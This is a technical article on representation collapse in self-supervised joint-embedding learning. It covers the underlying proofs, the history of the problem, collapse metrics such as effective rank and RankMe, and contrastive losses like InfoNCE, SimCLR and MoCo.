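# Representation collapse in self-supervised joint-embedding learning

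## Joint-embedding training and why a constant output minimises its loss

Joint-embedding learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The training program takes one input, usually an image, makes two altered copies of it, passes both through the network, and adjusts the network's weights to bring the two outputs closer together. Researchers hope that the information preserved across changes of crop or colour, such as the fact that a photograph shows a dog, is also what later users of the network will need. However, a network that gives the same output for every image makes the two outputs match perfectly but is useless. Researchers call this failure representation collapse. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes it as a loss of discriminative structure in which distinct inputs become indistinguishable.

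People accept the risk of collapse because labels are expensive. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medicine, where labels are expensive and the task may not be known in advance. Self-supervised learning, the wider family that includes joint-embedding methods, makes its training targets from the raw data instead. The family also includes large language models, which learn from unlabelled text, and SEER, a vision model trained on a billion images.

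### One image through the network

Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the program makes two randomly altered copies. For each copy, it cuts out part of the photograph, resizes that part and shifts its colours, and it may also blur it or flip it left to right. These alterations are called augmentations, and each altered copy is a view. Whoever chooses the augmentations is judging what doesn't matter in a picture. Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, point out that a car flipped left to right is still a car, while a vertical flip can put the sky at the bottom.

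Both views go through the encoder, the network that the user keeps after training. Its output is the representation, a long list of numbers. A smaller network, the projector, turns the representation into a second list of numbers, the embedding, and the program computes the loss on the embeddings. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) describes a stripped-down method of this type called SimSiam. Its encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, its projector has three layers, and each embedding has 2,048 numbers. The same weights process both views. The program computes the loss for each image in a batch of 512, averages the results, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that average.

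After training, the user discards the projector. Balestriero and colleagues report that the representation from before the projector works better for later tasks.

Training uses no labels, so we can't tell from a low loss whether the encoder has learned anything useful. The usual check is a linear probe. Chen and He freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier with labels on its representations of the ImageNet training set (photographs in 1,000 classes), and measure accuracy on the validation set. A linear classifier can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so high accuracy means that the representations already contained the class information in an easily readable form. SimSiam scores 67.7% after 100 passes through the data. An encoder with a constant output scores 0.1%, the same as guessing, because the classifier receives the same input for every image and must give the same answer.

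### The agreement loss, written two ways

Call the embeddings of the two views $z_1$ and $z_2$. The agreement loss is the part of the training loss that falls as they come closer together. Some methods use the mean squared distance,

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_1 - z_2\|^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images and over random augmentations. Others use the negative cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

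$$L_{\cos} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\|z_1\|\,\|z_2\|}\right].$$

For vectors of length 1 these are the same loss in different units. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\|z_1 - z_2\|^2 = \|z_1\|^2 + \|z_2\|^2 - 2\,z_1 \cdot z_2 = 2 - 2\cos(z_1, z_2),$$

so $L_{\text{dist}} = 2 + 2L_{\cos}$. The squared distance runs from 0 to 4 while the negative cosine runs from -1 to 1, and whatever minimises one minimises the other.

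Mean squared distance and cosine similarity differ when embeddings are not scaled to unit length. Halving every embedding cuts the mean squared distance to a quarter, although the network still distinguishes exactly the same images. Cosine similarity ignores length, so shrinking the embeddings does not change it, but using it does not prevent all the embeddings from pointing the same way.

### The proof

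Suppose the network gives the same non-zero embedding $c$ for every input. Then $z_1 = z_2 = c$ for every pair of views, so the squared distance is $\|c - c\|^2 = 0$ and the negative cosine is $-1$. A squared distance cannot be below 0 and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the constant output minimises both losses.

The constant $c$ must be non-zero when the loss compares angles, because a zero vector has no angle. For the squared distance, $c = 0$ also works. The argument doesn't depend on the type of data, the augmentations, the amount of data or the size of the network, so it also holds for sound recordings or random noise. It requires only that the network can produce a constant output. Any network whose last layer adds a bias can do this with that layer's weights set to zero and its bias set to $c$. A larger dataset or better augmentations therefore don't stop a constant output from minimising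 the loss.

A constant output also minimises the loss when a method adds a predictor or a stop-gradient, as many do. A predictor is an extra network on one branch that predicts the other branch's embedding. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) uses a predictor that ignores its input and outputs $c$ from its bias, which makes the prediction loss exactly zero. A stop-gradient treats one branch's output as fixed when computing weight updates. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, with a predictor, a constant output still reaches -1 on the cosine loss, with or without the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient doesn't affect this result because it changes the gradient of the loss but not its value.

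An encoder that gave each photograph its own vector, identical for all views of that photograph, would also score 0. It might be very useful, but its loss would be the same as the constant's. With real augmentations, the constant probably scores better than a useful encoder. One crop of the dog photograph may show an ear and the other a patch of grass, and an encoder that keeps much detail about what is in a crop will place them some distance apart. Its loss will therefore normally be slightly above the minimum, which the constant reaches exactly. Collapse also happens in practice. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient from SimSiam, the loss quickly reached its minimum of -1 and the probe scored 0.1%.

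### Reconstruction losses don't have this minimum

An autoencoder, an older kind of self-supervised network, compresses an image to a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. Its loss is the squared error between the rebuilt image and the original. If the code is the same for every image, the rebuilt picture $c$ is the same too, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu - c\|^2,$$

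where $x$ is an image and $\mu$ is the average of all the images. The best constant is therefore the average image, and it still costs the full variance of the data. Take a dataset of two one-pixel images, one black (0) and one white (1). The constant answer of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, while a code that records which of the two images came in gets the error down to 0.

The autoencoder's target is the image, which does not depend on the network's weights. In joint-embedding training, both sides of the comparison are outputs of the network being trained, so training can lower the loss by changing the target.

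One reason not to train by reconstruction instead is that images hold a lot of detail that later tasks don't need, as Uelwer and colleagues note, and a pixel loss penalises errors in all of it. Reconstruction also allows shortcuts. A masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches of an image, can rely on copying from neighbouring pixels, so its designers hide around 75% of the patches to make that hard.

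Some researchers want to combine the two approaches. Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, start from the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the network predicts the embedding of one part of an input from the embedding of another. They observe that constant encoders trivially bring its loss to zero. Their version adds decoders that rebuild the input, and it beats a standard JEPA on real-world datasets. Those datasets are tables of numbers and categories, which contain far less irrelevant detail than photographs, so it remains unclear whether adding decoders is worthwhile for images.

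### Where the idea came from

Collapse is about as old as joint-embedding training. Becker and Hinton's *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992) proposed training small network modules to agree with each other on related parts of the same scene, instead of using an external teacher. Neighbouring modules received neighbouring patches of a random-dot stereo image. These patches had only the depth of the surface in common, and the modules learned to extract it.

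In *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, Becker and Hinton write that minimising the squared difference between two modules' outputs usually makes each module produce the same constant. To prevent this, they measured agreement relative to how much the outputs vary across inputs, using a ratio of variances. Shrinking both outputs leaves this ratio unchanged, so it no longer improves the objective.

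Schmidhuber and Prelinger (1992), in *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, whose journal version followed in 1993, set the problem out as a conflict between two goals. Hearing "Henrietta eats", a listener can predict that some food will come next, but not which food. Their system had one network classify the next word while a second network, seeing only the earlier words, predicted the classification. Predictions should match classifications, and different inputs should get different classifications. They gave each goal its own term and minimised

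$$\varepsilon M + (1 - \varepsilon) D,$$

where $M$ is the mismatch between prediction and classification, $D$ is a penalty for classifications that fail to tell inputs apart, and $\varepsilon$ sets the balance. For $D$ they tried several things, among them a variance term and an autoencoder. A good deal of the recent literature has this same shape, an agreement term plus something that keeps the outputs apart.

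The shared-weight design got the name "Siamese" from a commercial project at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994), in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, ran two signatures through two identical networks and compared the outputs by their cosine. The target was 1 for two genuine signatures and -0.9 or -1 when one was a forgery. Collapse to a constant was unlikely because a constant output gives every pair a cosine of 1, which is far from the target for the half of the labelled training pairs that contained a forgery. The team also found that half of one network's 76 outputs were redundant. This resembles what researchers now call dimensional collapse, in which embeddings differ between inputs but use only part of the available space.

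Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) made this argument in nearly its modern form in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. They wrote that only pulling similar pairs together will usually collapse the mapping, because a constant output makes the loss zero. They added a second term that pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they reach a set distance. In one experiment, the similar pairs included handwritten digits and copies shifted sideways by a few pixels, a technique that would now be called data augmentation.

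### Changing the optimum or changing the path

Some modern remedies change the loss so that a constant output no longer minimises it. Examples are Hadsell and colleagues' repulsion term and penalties on embeddings that vary too little across a batch. Other remedies leave the constant as a perfect solution but change how training updates the weights, so that it reaches a different solution. These include the stop-gradient and taking the target from a slowly updated copy of the network. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) makes a similar division, into explicit regularisation and architectural constraints. Gögl and Yau state that stop-gradients and slow copies may help in practice but do not remove the constant solutions from the objective.

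Changing the loss takes more than adding a term that dislikes constants. Say the penalty is $R$ and its weight is $\lambda$. A constant has perfect agreement, so it pays only $\lambda R(c)$. A useful network $f$ with agreement loss $A(f)$ beats it only if

$$A(f) + \lambda R(f) < \lambda R(c).$$

If $\lambda$ is too small, a constant output can still minimise the total loss. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* includes a proof that each of its penalties is strictly positive at the collapsed solution. Any such penalty needs that property, but the property alone doesn't guarantee that another solution has a lower total loss than the constant.

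The loss function can't explain how methods that change only the training path avoid collapse. The explanation depends on whether training that starts near the constant output moves towards it or away from it, so *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) treats collapse as a matter of stability. In these methods, a falling training loss is equally consistent with learning and with collapse. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* therefore advises experimenters to ignore the loss as evidence and to measure degeneracy directly, with a probe and a count of the dimensions that the embeddings use.

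## Kinds of collapse and how they are measured

When a network collapses, its outputs lose their spread, either altogether or in some directions. The direct way to detect collapse is therefore to measure that spread. Pass $N$ images through the network and collect the embeddings $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(N)}$, each a list of $d$ numbers, with mean $\bar z$. Their covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z^{(i)}-\bar z\right)\left(z^{(i)}-\bar z\right)^{\top}.$$

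The diagonal of this $d \times d$ matrix holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries show how pairs of dimensions vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0$ are the variances along $d$ perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

In complete collapse, all the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix are zero. They add up to the average squared distance between an embedding and the mean embedding, so they can all be zero only if every image gets the same embedding.

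In dimensional collapse, only some eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix are zero or nearly zero. There is no agreed threshold for "nearly zero". If the embeddings have three dimensions, one zero eigenvalue means that they all lie on a plane, and two mean that they lie on a line. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) shows that dimensional collapse happens even in methods that push the embeddings of different images apart.

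Dimensional collapse isn't always a fault. In *iQRL* (2024), a paper on training agents to control simulated bodies, Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues point out that people often want a representation with fewer dimensions than the input. In their experiments, dimensional collapse was harmless in some tasks but could stop the agent from learning in some of the more complex ones.

*Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2024) lists two finer types of collapse. In cluster collapse, a method that assigns inputs to a set of cluster centres leaves some centres unused. In intracluster collapse, the embeddings inside a cluster become almost identical, so a network might separate dogs from cars but give all dogs almost the same embedding. Intracluster collapse may not show up in the eigenvalues of $C$, because tight clusters can still lie in many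 different directions.

### Standard deviation per channel

The check that needs the least computation uses only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Chen and He scale every embedding to length 1, compute the standard deviation of each channel (dimension) across images, and average over the channels. A constant output gives 0. A healthy network should give about $1/\sqrt{d}$ if each channel has mean zero, because the squares of the $d$ numbers in a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a typical square is $1/d$. Chen and He derive this value for an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that spreads equally in all directions. With SimSiam's 2,048 channels, it is about 0.022. Their normal training run stayed near this value, while the run without the stop-gradient went to 0.

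This check needs no labels and catches complete collapse, but it can miss dimensional collapse. Suppose a network gives half of all images the embedding $(1, 1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{d}$ and the other half its negative. Every channel then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the value expected without collapse, but all the embeddings lie on one line and can only separate images into two groups.

In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) produced something close to this in practice. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the squared distance between 128-dimensional embeddings as the loss. One network was plain, a second had a layer that rescaled each embedding dimension to variance 1 across the batch, and a third had a layer that also removed the correlations between dimensions.

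| Network | Standard deviation | Average correlation strength | Training loss | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Variance standardised | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
| Variance standardised and correlations removed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

The second network has the same standard deviation as the third, yet its dimensions are almost copies of each other. If every pair of its 128 dimensions had a correlation of exactly 0.99, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be $1 + 127 \times 0.99 \approx 126.7$ and the other 127 would be 0.01 each, so about 99% of the variance would lie in a single direction. Correlation is also not enough on its own, because it ignores scale. The plain network has collapsed completely but scores better on this measure than the second one.

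### Effective rank

Researchers can count the dimensions in use by computing the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of a matrix $Z$ whose $N$ rows are the embeddings. If the mean is subtracted from every row, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/N$. Dimensional collapse appears as a steep drop in the spectrum, the plot of the singular values from largest to smallest.

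A single number is easier to compare across a hundred training runs than a plot. An obvious choice is the rank, which is the number of singular values above zero. Because rounding errors can make a true zero slightly positive, one standard fix is to count only singular values above a threshold. For 25,600 embeddings in 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold is roughly 0.25% of the largest singular value. A small change in a singular value near the threshold can therefore change the measured rank by one.

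Effective rank avoids the threshold. It turns the singular values into shares that add up to 1, takes the entropy of the shares, and exponentiates:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \operatorname{erank}(Z) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right).$$

With singular values $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, every share is $1/4$, the entropy is $\log 4$, and the effective rank is 4. With $(1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, the sum is 1.3 and the shares are about $(0.77, 0.077, 0.077, 0.077)$. The entropy is about 0.79, so the effective rank is $e^{0.79} \approx 2.2$. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, because none of the singular values is zero.

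Some researchers compute effective rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. In the second example, assuming zero mean, the inputs become $(1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$ and the effective rank falls from 2.2 to about 1.2. Effective ranks from papers that use different conventions are therefore not comparable.

Effective rank can also miss collapse, because multiplying all the embeddings by the same number leaves it unchanged. A network that outputs a constant plus a trace of random noise can therefore have full effective rank once the mean has been subtracted. The collapse is visible in the standard deviation of the embeddings, which is very small.

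Effective rank also counts only linear dimensions. Points around a circle differ only in their angle, but they have an effective rank of 2. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) trained networks whose encoder passed 2,048 numbers to a projector with 8,192 outputs, and some embeddings had an effective rank above 2,048. A projector can bend the encoder's output into extra dimensions but can't add information to it, so they counted any value above 2,048 as 2,048.

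### Does rank predict accuracy?

Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, but people usually use them to choose its settings. They train several networks with different learning rates or loss weights, run a labelled probe on each, and keep the best. Garrido and colleagues proposed comparing the networks by RankMe instead, which is the effective rank of a network's embeddings of the training images. They pick the run with the highest value or, if neighbouring settings tie, the first one to reach it.

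Their theoretical argument is that a linear probe computes weighted sums, so the rank of its output can be at most one more than the rank of its input. If the correct answers, written as a matrix with a column for each class, have a higher rank than that, the probe can't reproduce them exactly. This limits how low the squared error can go, but a probe can classify accurately without reproducing the answers exactly. In principle, a linear classifier can separate a thousand classes in two dimensions if they sit at evenly spaced points around a circle. The effect of rank on accuracy therefore has to be measured empirically.

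The team trained 110 ResNet-50 models with five methods: SimCLR, which pushes different images apart; VICReg, which penalises correlation and low variance; two variants of VICReg; and DINO, which is based on clustering. The main runs made 100 passes through ImageNet. The team then tested the models on 11 datasets, including satellite images, car models and a counting task. Among models trained with the same method, those with higher rank generally had higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO.

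Choosing settings by rank, using RankMe, worked nearly as well as choosing them with ImageNet labels. Across nine searches, each over one setting of one method, the label-chosen run scored 0 to 1.2 percentage points higher than the rank-chosen run, averaged over the 11 datasets, with a mean gap of about 0.4 points. This small gap is meaningful because the candidates varied in quality. In one SimCLR search, RankMe picked a run that scored 68.3% on ImageNet, while α-ReQ, another label-free measure, which fits a power law to the spectrum, picked one that scored 32.3%.

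On some datasets, RankMe's choice trails the label-based choice by more than the average. For the weight of VICReg's covariance penalty, RankMe's choice scored 51.1% on the car dataset, compared with 55.7% for the label-based choice. For SimCLR's temperature, which controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images, RankMe's choice scored 48.0% on the counting task, compared with 51.9% for the label-based choice.

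Garrido and colleagues conclude that high rank is necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient. Some of their runs had full rank and poor accuracy, and the best VICReg run on the car dataset did not have the highest rank. They also warn against using rank to compare different methods. SimCLR's embeddings had low rank, but its best ImageNet score was 68.5%, and VICReg's was 68.6%. The correlations above 0.99 that they report are between the rank of a network's embeddings on ImageNet and their rank on other datasets, not between rank and accuracy. All of this evidence comes from the group that proposed the measure.

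### Probes and nearest neighbours

Testing a representation on labelled images measures its usefulness more directly than rank does. Besides the linear probe, Chen and He used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image according to the training images whose outputs are closest to its own. The classifier has no weights to train, so they could run it throughout the network's training and see its accuracy rise.

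Probe and rank can disagree, as Radha and Goktas (2026) clearly show in *UWM-JEPA*. They trained several encoders to predict their own future outputs from partial observations of a small simulated system, of the kind used to test controllers. They then tested whether a linear probe could recover a velocity that the observations did not show. They scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the velocity's variation that it explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They counted a run as failed if its $R^2$ was below 0.05 or the effective rank of its covariance matrix was below 2.

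A plain feed-forward network had a non-trivial rank, so it would have passed a rank check, but its probe score was close to zero. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, failed mainly through low rank. The comparison is small, and Radha and Goktas show the ranks only as points on a plot.

They also go too far in treating a near-zero $R^2$ as direct evidence of collapse. The feed-forward network's outputs still varied in more than one direction, so by the covariance definition it has not collapsed, although it is useless for this task. The outputs may have tracked the system's position, or only noise, and left out the velocity.

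A probe can also fail to detect collapse. The plain network of Hua and colleagues gave every image the same embedding, but its probe scored 35%, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe reads the representation, which comes before the projector and probably had not become constant. Hua and colleagues note that almost no gradient flows back to the encoder once the embeddings are identical. The encoder may therefore have kept whatever image information an almost untrained network passes through.

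### Why the training loss is no diagnostic

In the table of CIFAR-10 results, the loss ranks the three networks in the wrong order, with the worst at 0 and the best at 39. Two unrelated embeddings with variance 1 in each of 128 dimensions would have an average squared distance of $2 \times 128 = 256$, so the best network still places two views of the same image far closer together than unrelated embeddings. The second network's embeddings lie almost on a line, but this can't be detected from its loss of 7, which is well above the minimum.

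Radha and Goktas argue that when penalties against collapse are added, the total loss levels off near some fixed value above zero whether or not the encoder has collapsed, so the two training curves can look almost the same. They show no curves to support this, and it is doubtful for complete collapse. VICReg's variance penalty is 0 for a dimension whose standard deviation is at least 1, and it rises to 1 when the standard deviation is 0, so anyone who logs that term separately would notice a complete collapse. The claim is more plausible for partial failures. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) points out that even without any collapse, a network that predicts embeddings well has not necessarily recovered the states behind its data.

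The loss helps in interpreting a chance-level probe score. Chen and He warn that such a score doesn't prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverges can produce it too. When they froze SimSiam's predictor at its random starting weights, the probe scored 1.5%, close to the 0.1% of a collapsed network. But the loss stayed high, which means the embeddings never came to agree, whereas in the collapsed run the loss fell straight to its minimum.

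## Negative pairs

Contrastive methods train a network to identify which two views in a batch came from the same image. Each view has one partner, the other view of the same image, and forms negative pairs with the views of every other image. The loss falls when a view's embedding is closer to its partner's embedding than to those of its negatives. A network with a constant output gives partners matching embeddings, but those embeddings contain no information about which views are partners.

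*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, the most common loss that uses negative pairs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which is based on InfoNCE.

### Picking the partner out of the batch

A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ embeddings. Let $s_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity between embeddings $i$ and $k$. If $j$ is the partner of $i$, SimCLR's loss for embedding $i$ is

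$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}.$$

The fraction turns the similarities into probabilities over the $2N-1$ candidates. The loss is therefore the usual cross-entropy loss for a classifier, with the partner as the correct answer. The program averages it over all $2N$ embeddings. Dividing by a small temperature $\tau$ magnifies the differences between similarities, so the most similar candidates get most of the probability.

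With 4,096 images there are 8,191 candidates, one partner and 8,190 negatives. If every embedding is the same, every cosine is 1 and

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{1/\tau}}{8191\,e^{1/\tau}} = \log 8191 \approx 9.01.$$

Giving every candidate the same probability also produces this loss, at any temperature. A network that gives partners a cosine of 1 and negatives a cosine of 0 has a loss of $\log(1 + 8190\,e^{-1/\tau})$, which is about 0.32 at a temperature of 0.1. Constant embeddings therefore no longer minimise the loss, although embeddings can still lose some of their dimensions. At a temperature of 1, this network's loss is 8.0, only slightly lower than that of constant embeddings, because cosines can't differ by more than 2 and the terms for the 8,190 negatives add up.

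### Why near negatives push hardest

Write $u$ for embedding $i$ scaled to length 1, $v_k$ for the other scaled embeddings, $p_k$ for their probabilities, and a plus sign for the partner. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_+)\,v_+ - \sum_{k \in \text{negatives}} p_k\,v_k\Big].$$

Training moves $u$ against this gradient, towards the partner with weight $(1-p_+)/\tau$ and away from each negative with weight $p_k/\tau$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the weights on the negatives add up to the weight on the partner. Two negatives with similarities $s_a$ and $s_b$ have weights in the ratio $e^{(s_a - s_b)/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.1, a negative at cosine 0.5 has about 148 times the weight of one at cosine 0. At a temperature of 1, the ratio is about 1.6.

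When all the embeddings are identical, the pull and the pushes cancel and the gradient is zero, so training that started there would stay there. When the embeddings are only nearly identical, the probabilities are nearly equal, and $u$ moves in the direction $v_+ - \bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the candidates. These steps amplify any small difference from the rest of the batch that the two views of an image share, which moves the embeddings away from collapse.

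Chen and colleagues measured how temperature affects accuracy, with 4,096 candidates for each embedding. They report the entropy of the probabilities, whose exponential is roughly the number of candidates the probability is spread over.

| Temperature | Candidates sharing the weight | Correct partner chosen | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
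| 0.5 | 3,600 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 59.1% | 58.0% |

The network that found partners most often did not have the best representation. With a temperature of 100 and embeddings not scaled to length 1, it found the partner 92.1% of the time, but the probe scored only 57.0%.

InfoNCE probably owes much of its advantage over older contrastive losses to how it weights near negatives. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, InfoNCE scored 63.9%, while a margin loss, which stops pushing a negative away once it is far enough, scored 50.9%. The margin loss's score rose to 57.5% when the team used a hand-written rule to select close negatives.

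### Alignment and uniformity

Van den Oord and colleagues justified InfoNCE using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They showed that, with $N$ candidates, the mutual information is at least $\log N$ minus the best achievable loss. A constant output carries no information, and its loss of $\log N$ correctly gives a lower bound of zero.

Mutual information is a poor explanation of why InfoNCE works. InfoNCE's lower bound on mutual information can't exceed $\log N$, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that the true value for natural images is probably higher. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) modified InfoNCE to estimate mutual information accurately in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, but the change did not improve accuracy on downstream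 tasks. They think the benefit comes from learning density ratios, which measure how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explain the loss geometrically. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere. Alignment means that partners are close together, and uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. Let $z$ and $z^+$ be the embeddings of two views of one image, and $z$ and $z'$ those of two independently drawn images. The two measures are

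$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|z - z^+\|^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\,e^{-t\|z - z'\|^2}.$$

Lower is better for both measures, and the usual settings are $\alpha = 2$ and $t = 2$. With $\alpha = 2$, the alignment measure is the squared-distance agreement loss. A constant output has perfect alignment, because every distance is 0, and the worst possible uniformity, $\log 1 = 0$. Outputs spread evenly in 128 dimensions have a uniformity of about -3.9.

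The exponential matters because average pairwise distance, a simpler measure of spread, is optimised by any distribution with mean zero, as Wang and Isola note. A network that sends half of all images to one point and the other half to the opposite point would therefore get a perfect score on average distance, but its $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is about -0.7, far from -3.9.

Wang and Isola prove that, as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the contrastive loss minus $\log M$ approaches

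$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,[z \cdot z^+] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{z \cdot z'/\tau}\Big].$$

Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity, if a network can achieve it, minimises the second. For a constant output, the terms are $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$, which cancel and leave $\log M$, the loss of a blind guess. The two goals conflict on a finite dataset because perfect alignment maps each image to a single point, and a finite set of points can't cover a sphere evenly.

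Wang and Isola tested whether alignment and uniformity matter in practice by training more than 500 encoders on images and text with different mixtures of the losses. The encoders that were good on both measures generally did best on later tasks. The two measures also worked as a training loss on images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best encoder trained only on alignment and uniformity scored 74.6%, compared with 72.8% for the best contrastive one. On the full ImageNet, the gap was only about 0.2 points. They also further trained a contrastive encoder that had a badly chosen temperature. Its accuracy improved when they optimised both measures and fell when they optimised only one. This is better evidence than the correlation across encoders because every run started from the same network.

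The claim that training only on alignment and uniformity gives results comparable to or better than contrastive training holds less well for text. Sentence encoders trained this way scored 73.8% at classifying film reviews, while contrastive ones scored 77.5%. On product reviews, the scores were 81.0% and 83.9%.

When Wang and Isola gave alignment far more weight than uniformity, the network collapsed completely. Accuracy stayed fairly steady as long as the ratio of the weights was below about 4.

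### The cost of many negatives

SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so using more negatives requires a bigger batch. Bigger batches need more memory, because the program must keep the intermediate results for every view until it has computed the gradients. Chen and colleagues used 32 to 128 Google TPU cores and batches of up to 8,192 images. Uelwer and colleagues note that SimCLR is easier to implement than methods that store old embeddings, but few people have that much hardware.

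The number of negatives affects the size of the gradient as well as the difficulty of the task. Suppose the partner is at cosine 0.9, the negatives are at cosine 0 and the temperature is 0.1. With 8,190 negatives, the factor $1 - p_+$ is about 0.50. A batch of 128 images gives only 254 negatives and a factor of about 0.03, so with the smaller batch the embedding hardly moves, although its partner is still some distance away. One remedy, the decoupled contrastive loss, leaves the partner out of the sum in the denominator, which replaces $1 - p_+$ with 1. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives this loss from a supervised learning problem.

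*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He et al., 2019) introduced MoCo, which avoids large batches by reusing embeddings from earlier batches as negatives. MoCo keeps 65,536 embeddings in a queue, adding the 256 newest and dropping the 256 oldest at each step. No gradients flow into the stored embeddings, so they need little memory.

The difficulty is that the encoder changes during training, so old embeddings may not be comparable with new ones. MoCo therefore computes the stored embeddings with a second, slowly changing encoder. After each step, its weights $\theta_k$ move a little towards the weights $\theta_q$ of the encoder in training:

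$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q.$$

The default for $m$ is 0.999. In tests with a smaller queue, the probe scored 59.0% at this setting and 55.2% at 0.9, and training failed to converge at 0. The probe scored 60.6% with the full queue and 58.0% with a memory bank, which stores an embedding for every image in the dataset and refreshes it only when that image next comes up. MoCo ran on 8 GPUs. A later version with a better projector and augmentations reached 71.1%, while SimCLR reached 70.0% with the same size of encoder and a wider set of augmentations. Contrastive training therefore doesn't strictly need huge batches.

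Both teams also had to stop the network from using batch normalisation to identify views of the same image. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the images on the same device. Views on the same device share these statistics, so the network can use them to match views without learning anything about the image's content. Chen and colleagues computed the statistics across all devices, while He and colleagues shuffled the images between devices.

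Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, measured how much small batches reduce the accuracy of SimCLR and of their own method, BYOL, which uses no negative pairs and trains a network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Every run made 300 passes through ImageNet. For smaller batches, the team averaged the gradients of several batches before each update, so every update still used 4,096 images, but each SimCLR embedding had only the negatives in its own small batch.

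| Batch size | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| 1,024 | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| 512 | 66.5% | 72.2% |
| 256 | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| 128 | 63.6% | 69.6% |

As the batch size fell from 4,096 to 256, SimCLR lost 3.6 points of accuracy and BYOL lost 0.7. The last halving, from 128 to 64, hurt BYOL more than SimCLR, which Grill and colleagues attribute to batch normalisation working poorly on small batches. SimCLR's score at 256 is uncertain, because the best and worst of its three runs were about 4 points apart.

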